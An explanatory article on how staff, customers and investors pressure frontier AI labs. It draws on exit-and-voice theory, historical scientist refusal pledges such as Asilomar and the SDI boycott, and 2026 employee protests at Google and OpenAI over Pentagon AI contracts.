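# Pressure on AI companies through their employees, customers and shareholders

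## What gives staff, customers and investors power over an AI company?

Early in 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The same year, a shareholder proposal on the risks of AI failed in a vote at a large listed technology company.

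Staff, customers and investors have all put pressure on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, without needing a new law or a lawsuit. A lab needs staff to build its models, customers to pay for them and investors to fund them, so campaigners who have no authority over the company can try to influence it through these groups. Some campaigners want better safety practice, some want an end to military work or to executives' political donations, and some want the whole field to slow down.

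### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. Customers can buy elsewhere, employees can quit and investors can sell, all of which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and press for change by complaining, petitioning or voting, which he called voice. Exit needs nobody else's agreement, but it gives managers little information, since they see sales fall and have to guess why. People who complain can explain what is wrong, but complaining takes effort and managers can ignore it.

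Leaving and complaining also interfere with each other. A believable threat to leave gives a complaint weight, but actual leaving removes the people most likely to complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The shippers who cared most about service had already moved to the roads, which removed the railway's most demanding critics, and the state covered the railway's deficits, so the lost income put little pressure on it to improve. Hirschman used the word "loyalty" for whatever keeps unhappy people from leaving at once. He thought a moderate amount of it was useful because demanding people then stay long enough to be heard. A safety researcher thinking of resigning from a lab faces much the same trade-off.

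Exit can also achieve nothing when several firms are equally disappointing. Each loses unhappy customers to the others but gains theirs, so no firm notices a fall in sales. In AI, the movement may well be mostly one way, with staff, customers, contracts or capital leaving the company under pressure for its rivals. This is displacement, and it means the campaign may have hurt its target without changing what the industry does.

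### When a group has leverage

Leaving or complaining puts pressure on a company only if it has something to lose. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in "Power-Dependence Relations" (1962), defined one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. A company depends more on a group the more it wants what the group controls and the harder that is to get elsewhere. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) adds that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits from success whether or not they took part, and that large, scattered groups fail more often than small ones. So a group has leverage when its members can act together and the company needs what they supply and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

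OpenAI's staff met all of these conditions in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. This is probably the clearest display of staff power at any AI company. But staff can use such power for any goal. These employees wanted their chief executive back, not more caution, and many of them held equity whose value depended on the company's survival.

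### What the labs depend on

**Customers.** OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Businesses and consumers each supplied about half, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal (2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*). Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was higher, at $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The two totals are not strictly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

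Anthropic also relies far less on individuals. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of its revenue came from customers who pay by usage and about 20% from subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The subscription figure includes both company and personal plans, so individual subscribers must account for less than a fifth of revenue, perhaps much less.

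ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, so roughly one user in twelve pays (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The paying total includes business subscriptions, but OpenAI has not said how many. Anthropic disclosed no user numbers in its prospectus. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% will use Google's Gemini and 5.4% will use Anthropic's Claude.

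If a million individuals cancelled ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose roughly half a percent of its revenue or a little more, which is over $50 million a quarter. They make up at least 1% of individual subscribers, and consumers bring in half the revenue. (This assumes that consumer revenue is nearly all subscriptions and that those who leave pay the average.) Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's five largest customers together supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of around $550 million a quarter each, so one such customer is worth about ten times as much to Anthropic as a million subscribers are to OpenAI. However, customers that large may never want what campaigners want.

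Anthropic counts the computing it spends on free chatbot users as a sales and marketing expense, so a free user who leaves saves the company money in the short run. But the company also loses someone who might have got into the habit of using the chatbot and later persuaded an employer to buy it.

**Staff.** Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, as Nolan reported, and spent $1.7 billion on their pay in the third quarter. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average at about $107,000 per person per month across all staff. Scarce researchers can cost far more. Kabir mentions one whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and who left after a year. Pay on that scale is good evidence that the labs find such people hard to replace. It also means that employees who resign on principle give up a great deal,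 and that rivals are ready to hire them.

Anthropic told investors that it could face low morale and departures if employees came to feel it was not living up to its safety values. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence that management is worried, but it accurately describes how employees can put pressure on the company. It is less clear how long they will keep this leverage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus as a plan for AI that helps to build better AI. If that plan works, the company will need its researchers less, and they will have less leverage.

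**Investors.** OpenAI depends heavily on investors. It made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, spending more than two dollars for each dollar it earned, and it needs outside money to cover the difference. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic is in a stronger financial position. Its operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, and by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from the prospectus. A company with that much cash can withstand a fair amount of exit, as the Nigerian railway did with state money. But Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, far more than it holds, and will have to get the rest from customers or new capital.

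### Which companies have public shareholders

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, while Alphabet and Amazon each own part of Anthropic. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years, so anyone can buy their shares. Shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough can put a request to a vote at the annual meeting, though the result is usually not binding. But AI is only one part of these businesses. Investors cannot sell their stake in Google DeepMind while keeping their stake in Google's search engine, and customers who stop using Gemini may still use Gmail.

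Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI is still unlisted. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but has since put off any listing until 2027. Until it lists, the public cannot buy its shares on an exchange, and campaigners have no public annual meeting at which to submit a request.

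A stock market listing gives outside investors a vote, but that is far from control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board.

### Direct cost and reputation

One of the two ways staff, customers and investors can put pressure on a company is by costing it money directly. Subscribers stop paying, a departing team takes months to replace, or lenders and investors ask for better terms. The loss grows with the number of people who take part and how much each was worth to the company, and in principle it shows up in the accounts.

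A campaign can also hurt a company by damaging its reputation with outsiders, such as a ministry choosing a supplier, a graduate comparing two job offers, or a legislator deciding whether the industry needs a new rule. A single resignation can do this if enough newspapers report it, and so can a boycott in which few people cancel anything. Companies that have made more public promises are more exposed, because critics can compare their conduct with what they promised. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

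Analysts can roughly estimate lost sales, but the effect of reputational damage is harder to measure. A company that gives way after a week of bad headlines may have lost no revenue, and its executives have good reason to say they were planning the change anyway. Claims about reputation therefore rest mostly on timing and on comparison with companies that avoided bad press, and they deserve more doubt. Reputational damage can also become a financial cost, as when a lab's bad name puts off recruits and it has to pay more for those it hires.

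### How much a demand costs

A concession is a change a company makes to meet a demand in full or in part. Whether campaigners win one depends at least as much on what they ask for as on how hard they push. The cost to an AI company of meeting a demand ranges from almost nothing to ruinous, roughly as follows.

| Demand | What it costs the company | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report, for instance on safety tests | Staff time, perhaps some embarrassment | Read it |
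| Drop or add a contract clause, for instance one that forbids former staff to criticise the company | Little, unless the other party walks away | Read the contract, if somebody publishes or leaks it |
| Give up a customer or a line of work, for instance a military contract | The revenue, and perhaps the goodwill of a government | Fairly easy for public contracts, hard for secret ones |
| Delay a release, or move computing from products to safety research | Sales and ground lost to rivals | A delay is visible, but the use of computing is not |
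| Stop training a more capable model | Possibly the company's future position in the market | Very hard without access to its data centres |

A company that counted only money would give in whenever conceding cost less than the trouble it expected from refusing. Publishing a report costs so little that modest embarrassment can be enough to secure one. A million cancelled subscriptions would cost OpenAI more than $200 million a year, but no lab would abandon its next model to save that amount. Success rates therefore mean little on their own. A movement that wins nine of the ten reports it demands may be weaker than one that narrowly fails to end a large contract, and results from other industries apply to AI only when the demands were similarly expensive to meet.

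The cheapest demands in the table are usually, though not always, the easiest to verify. An executive's promise to make no more political donations costs the company nothing, and anyone can check it where the law requires disclosure. A promise to set aside a large share of computing for safety research would be expensive to keep, and outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the company is keeping it. This makes the promise tempting for a company under pressure, which could announce a large share and then provide a much smaller one.

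## What have scientists achieved by refusing to build a technology?

Companies and governments rarely give up research they want just because they are asked to. Scientists can instead announce together that they will not do the work. Such a refusal pledge is a kind of exit, although most signers give up future grants or collaborations rather than their jobs.

A pledge can deprive a project of people if the signers would have been asked to join and are hard to replace. A dozen signers may stop an experiment if they are the only people who know how to do it, while a thousand from the wrong field would have no effect. A pledge can also show legislators and the public that people who understand a technology want no part in it. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a teaching text about a pledge from the 1980s, points out that scientists who merely wanted to avoid the money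 could have turned it down in silence. To send a public message, signers need to be respected, but they don't have to be people the project needs.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford built a molecule that contained DNA from a monkey virus known to cause tumours. They planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might endanger people, and Berg held off. In a 1973 talk, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard it voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy formed a committee under Berg (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*).

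The committee published its answer in the journal *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to join the committee in putting off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Only 11 people signed the letter, but they included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together, so the researchers who were furthest ahead were among the first to stop. The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed.

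The pause lasted about seven months. Everybody observed it, including scientists who thought the fears exaggerated, though no law or funding rule required them to. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists agreed, despite some dissent, to resume most of the work under safety rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose.

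Enforcement came later, in July 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, issued guidelines and could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Most private biotechnology firms also followed the guidelines, though nobody could force them to. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) attributes this to the firms' wish to look prudent and avoid the stricter laws that Congress was considering.

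This is the most complete success any refusal by scientists has had, but it required little sacrifice. The signers gave up seven months, and nobody lost ground to a rival because the rivals were waiting too. Grace concludes that the dangers were almost non-existent, and doubts whether the scientists would have halted much of their field if the evidence had looked worse. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

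A later pause in biology was less successful. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers suspended experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. They promised a 60-day pause, extended it, and announced after about a year that they would resume in countries with approved guidelines. One of their stated aims was to explain the benefits of the work. Herzog and Parson think the researchers treated public fear as the main problem and wanted to keep control of the decision. The pause did not reassure critics. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for a wider set of experiments. Scientists who sign a pause can usually decide when it ends, so outsiders have a fair reason to distrust it.

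### The pledge against Star Wars money

President Reagan proposed in 1983 that the United States build a shield against nuclear missiles. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as Star Wars, opened an office to recruit universities. In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge among science and engineering departments. According to an early version printed in Physics Today, the programme and its political acceptance depended crucially on the participation of individual scientists.

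*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen 2018) reprints the final text of the pledge. The signers thought that no system could reliably protect the population and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They also feared that the programme would bring secrecy rules to campus, and believed that any well-known university that took part would help sell it to Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which is unusually clear because a grant either comes from the SDI office or does not.

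By May 1986 some 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Signing could cost scientists research funding. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* quotes an assistant professor who observed that the money was in the military and that other research funds were getting tight. A senior Pentagon official had also told senators that he did not care to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims.

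The pledge failed as a way of withholding labour. The SDI office told the Los Angeles Times that it had received 3,000 unsolicited university proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. Money would have gone unspent only if more than nine in ten applicants had withdrawn. The office's chief scientist, James Ionson, said that most signers worked in fields the programme did not need. He had reason to play down the pledge, but Lisbeth Gronlund, one of its organisers, also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

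The people the programme needed most worked in industrial and government laboratories, and they did not sign a pledge. Some wrote to Congress instead, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explains that laboratory staff had little control over where their funding came from, so a pledge to refuse SDI money might amount to a promise to resign. Professors, by contrast, could turn down one grant and apply for another.

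The same article reports a survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Signers therefore pledged to refuse work that most physicists, including many who disliked the programme, were willing to see done.

The boycott of SDI probably had more effect as a public message. Steve Nadis collected the evidence in 1988 for Science for the People, a magazine of politically active scientists, when more than 7,000 American scientists and engineers had signed the boycott pledge. Congressional aides told him that support for the programme had weakened and that the boycott was one cause, along with critical letters, polls and a report by two senators. The general in charge of SDI had admitted in 1986 that his side was "losing a little bit" and that he would have liked to have many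 of the signers on it.

None of this shows how much the pledge contributed, and although the physicists were right about the technology, it is hard to credit their refusal with the outcome. The administration asked for $5.7 billion for 1988, and even the cut of about $2 billion that Congress was seeking would have left the programme with nearly four times its 1983 budget. The shield was still far from complete when the Clinton administration dropped the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

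### Two refusals over AI weapons

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened an AI laboratory with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. Local media reported that it would work on AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed drones. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, had been asking the university about this since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. On 4 April Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries, among them Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter.

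The letter's signatories refused to visit KAIST, host its researchers or collaborate with any part of it until its president promised that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2018). Nobody had asked the signatories to build weapons themselves.

KAIST replied within hours that it had no such plans. Walsh, who had heard of four autonomous weapons projects at the laboratory, at first complained that the reply left some questions unanswered. But KAIST's president repeated the promise, and the researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after it began (Conn 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

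The researchers got what they had demanded. KAIST depends on its international reputation and could not easily replace 56 well-known collaborators, and issuing a statement took little effort. The demand did not require it to close the laboratory, end its work with Hanwha or let anyone inspect the research. The researchers had no way to check whether the university was telling the truth, and if it was, the boycott changed no research. Their achievement is best described as a public promise that critics could later hold against KAIST.

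That July the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, announced a much larger pledge. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* commits them to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The wording leaves a lot open. Google's own staff had spent that spring protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, but a system that analyses footage is not obviously a lethal autonomous weapon. A targeting system that waits for a soldier to press a button may also fall outside the pledge, even if the soldier always presses it.

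The pledge created no body to settle such cases or monitor the signers, and many of the firms most likely to build the weapons did not sign it. Specialist companies such as Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany have since hired AI engineers, and both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack. In February 2025 Google dropped a separate 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. The field has grown since the pledge, though the pledge may have kept some researchers and laboratories out of it.

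### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. They called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for attempts to do so. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project.

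The refusal to build mirror life resembles the 1974 letter more than any other case does. The people best placed to do the work were among those who refused it, and the act was narrow enough for a funder to recognise in a grant proposal. But this refusal came much earlier in the technology's development. Berg's colleagues gave up experiments they could have begun the following week, whereas the scientists who warned against mirror life thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Nobody has yet had to give up a finished discovery or a profitable product, so good compliance so far is weak evidence of what will happen once a mirror bacterium can be built. It will also get harder to decide which work to refuse, because chemists want mirror-image molecules for medicines and some of the same tools would bring a whole mirror cell closer. Herzog and Parson found this problem in the voluntary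 moratoria on human cloning of the late 1990s. A broad ban obstructs valuable work, while a narrow one loses its force as new techniques get round it.

### Calls to stop superintelligence

AI researchers have been more willing to ask others to stop than to promise to stop themselves. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none did. Musk signed the letter and founded a frontier lab, xAI, the same year. In October 2025 the institute published a statement, whose signers included Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

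Neither text requires signers to turn down any job, grant or experiment, so someone who builds frontier models can sign without changing anything at work. The texts may influence governments, but they don't directly reduce a lab's supply of researchers.

### Would somebody else have done the work?

The usual objection to refusing is that another scientist will take the job. This objection fits both SDI and autonomous weapons well. The replacements may be worse, though. Ionson reportedly consoled himself that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That is doubtful in physics, and if it is false, using weaker replacements would make the programme slower or more expensive, which is still far short of stopping it.

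The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research could not easily be replaced, because the possible replacements belonged to the same small community and had all agreed to wait. Once enough people have joined a pause, anyone who breaks it must publish the result in front of colleagues who gave up the same chance. Herzog and Parson report a similar case outside science. In the 1980s the British government meant to go on dumping radioactive waste at sea despite an international moratorium, but it had to stop because the seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. The union could withhold nearly all the labour the government needed, which no petition of physicists could do.

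In 1957, 18 prominent West German scientists declared that they would not take part in an atomic bomb project, but West Germany had already renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons on its own soil in 1954. Science for the People therefore claims too much when it presents the declaration as another success and credits it with ending the project.

### Conditions for a successful refusal

A small field helps. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the biologists of 1974 could agree partly because there were so few of them, and that competition and commercial pressure would make a similar consensus harder now. It also helps if the act being refused is narrow and easy to recognise, though the SDI pledge met that condition and the programme still didn't run short of applicants.

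The funder's attitude seems to matter more. The NIH wanted safety rules and could cut off researchers who broke them, whereas the SDI office wanted the work done. Funders explain why restraint lasted after the 1974 pause ended, but not the pause itself, which held without them. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. The threat of legislation also mattered, because it gave biologists who feared it a selfish reason to restrain themselves. All this rests on a handful of cases, and the famous ones are not a fair sample of all the times scientists have declined to do something.

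Work on superintelligence meets few of these conditions. Thousands of researchers work on it for competing companies, mostly in secret. Their funders are investors who want faster progress, and the pay is very high. A biologist could recognise a tumour virus spliced into a plasmid, but an AI researcher could not recognise on sight that a colleague's experiment was work on superintelligence. Most people able to train a frontier model are like the laboratory staff of 1986, who could not refuse the money without giving up their jobs. A pledge would be more likely to succeed if it named a specific technique that only a few specialists can carry out, and if those specialists signed before the technique was worth billions.

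## Can employees stop their company's military AI contracts?

Google's employees got the company to leave a military AI project in 2018. In April 2026 they tried to keep it out of a much broader one, but Google signed the contract within hours of their letter to the chief executive. By then, Google had made it riskier for its staff to protest, and the US government had given the company more to lose by refusing military work.

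### Project Maven

The US military used Project Maven's AI analysis of drone footage to help choose targets. Early in 2018, Google employees discovered that their company was supplying some of the software. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse the next year.

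A few days later Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with the principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

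Leaving Maven itself cost Google little. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that they hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir, so the protest changed what Google did but did not stop the military from getting the technology.

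### The Nimbus sit-ins

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract forbids both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. Google therefore could not meet protesters' demands without breaching the contract. Google has said the work is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence uses, but Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the company supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers.

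On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, over 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said they had all helped to disrupt work, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to debate politics, and the company continued with the Nimbus contract.

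Google responded more mildly to the 2018 protest, but signing a letter is less disruptive than occupying an office, so the two responses are not directly comparable. Still, anyone organising a protest at Google after April 2024 risked losing a well-paid job. In February 2025 the company also removed the list of excluded applications from its AI principles, which employees could have cited to oppose the next contract.

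### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" terms, which rule out any limits from the developer beyond those in law. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict the use of its products in defence work.

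As Anthropic's deadline approached, organisers from outside the companies published an open letter for Google and OpenAI employees to sign. The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by making each afraid that a rival would accept its terms first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They wanted the leaders of both companies to reject the terms together.

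More than 200 people had signed the open letter by the evening of 26 February. The total soon passed 450, and about half of those signers withheld their names from the public, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. It later reached nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The signers' reasoning works if each company would rather refuse but fears being the only one to do so, because learning that the others will refuse makes it safe to refuse too. But if a company gains by signing whatever its rivals do, a rival's refusal only means that a contract is available. OpenAI's conduct looks more like the second case. On 27 February Altman told employees that OpenAI would keep the same limits as Anthropic. Later that day, hours after the government had moved against Anthropic,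 OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The letter was also weak because it showed the views of some employees, not of the executives who would decide.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo* reported that 96 OpenAI employees had signed before the deal. Several employees criticised the deal publicly afterwards. Within days Altman admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and reopened the contract. The new wording, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), bars intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change before using the systems.

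This was a concession on one of the signers' two demands. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement with regard to surveillance, but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Other lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce it. The concession can't be credited to employees alone, because customers were also abandoning ChatGPT in protest that same weekend.

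### Google's classified deal

Google took two months longer to sign, and its history may be part of the reason. In March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out of Project Maven in 2018 and might pull out again. Google researchers had also just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the officials' doubts. The Maven protest still had some effect eight years later, though more on the Pentagon than on Google.

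Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was one of the people behind the new protests. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he did not expect Google to care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but thought it might care about losing a single star. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal, and Dean did sign the court brief.

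Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms, including terms for a review body whose advice Google could override only if it disclosed doing so. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees publicly asked Pichai to reject classified military work. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours later that day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers who have examined the wording think this statement isn't binding. Bullock reads the agreement as also requiring Google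 to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. He considered OpenAI's terms stricter, though OpenAI had published less of its contract.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. Hassabis has argued that AI companies need to work with governments for democratic values to prevail, and that Google's principles have not really changed, since it still weighs benefits against harms. He also expects formal oversight boards to fail in a crisis, and prefers to stay involved in decisions himself.

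Turner replies that a promise to decide each case on its merits is not a principle, because nobody can ever break it. Google will also find it hard to weigh the harms of uses that it cannot see. Some evidence supports Google, however. The company withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so it still turns down some work that is plainly about weapons. The classified deal is harder to review because it covers a general-purpose model whose uses the customer chooses later.

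### Why employees have less leverage

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the labour market first. Technology companies have been cutting costs and jobs, and hope that AI will replace some engineers. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), she says Google also learned from seeing how staff organised in 2018. It has since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues had never heard of the Pentagon deal, let alone the letter against it, because management announced neither the negotiations nor the signing.

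Fewer people have taken part, too. Nearly 5% of Alphabet's workforce signed the Maven letter. The April 2026 letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, or roughly 0.5% of a workforce that has since more than doubled. In July, 4,500 workers signed a petition asking Google for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Google's staff evidently still sign petitions in large numbers, but job security seems to have become the more pressing cause. A military petition as large as the one in 2018 might still worry Pichai, but nobody has managed to produce one since.

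The defence market has grown as well. In 2018 Google gave up one small AI contract and the chance of a cloud contract. Since 2022 it has shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and in 2025 the Pentagon awarded it and three other labs AI contracts of up to $200 million each. Alphabet could survive without this money. Turner thought management had more to fear from the government's other powers, including the antitrust cases against Google.

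Google can also point to rivals that have agreed to similar terms, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon listed Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. But Google left Maven in 2018 even though rivals were just as willing then, so their agreements explain Google's decision less well than they seem to. By April 2026, unlike in 2018, the government had punished a company for refusing.

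### Resignations over military work

Several people have since left, but no departure has reversed a contract. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March, objecting that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy (Oreskovic, Fortune, 2026). News reports called her the head of robotics, but OpenAI told The Decoder that she had run hardware and operations within the robotics division (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026).

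Turner left Google over the April deal. Dean left in August, on the day Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, according to Fortune (2026). Turner had hoped to threaten Google with this kind of loss, but Dean left more than three months after the signing. Turner concedes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over both the Pentagon deal and Nimbus. She had been working on ways to run electricity grids more efficiently, and told Breese that she had come to see the work as "building the nice face of the devil". She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, and used up her sick leave and holiday. The BBC spoke to several others who had left DeepMind or were preparing to leave, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over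 Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Liguori did win a concession, though it was an easy one for Google to make. She published her employment contract, which forbade her to criticise DeepMind for the rest of her life, and after other staff protested too, Google agreed to ease the terms for new hires, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported.

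### The union at DeepMind

A recognised union would give employees something more lasting than a petition. DeepMind's London staff are trying to form the first one at a frontier lab. In spring 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) polled its members there, and 98% backed the attempt. Staff who had not joined the union could not vote, so the figure does not measure support across the office.

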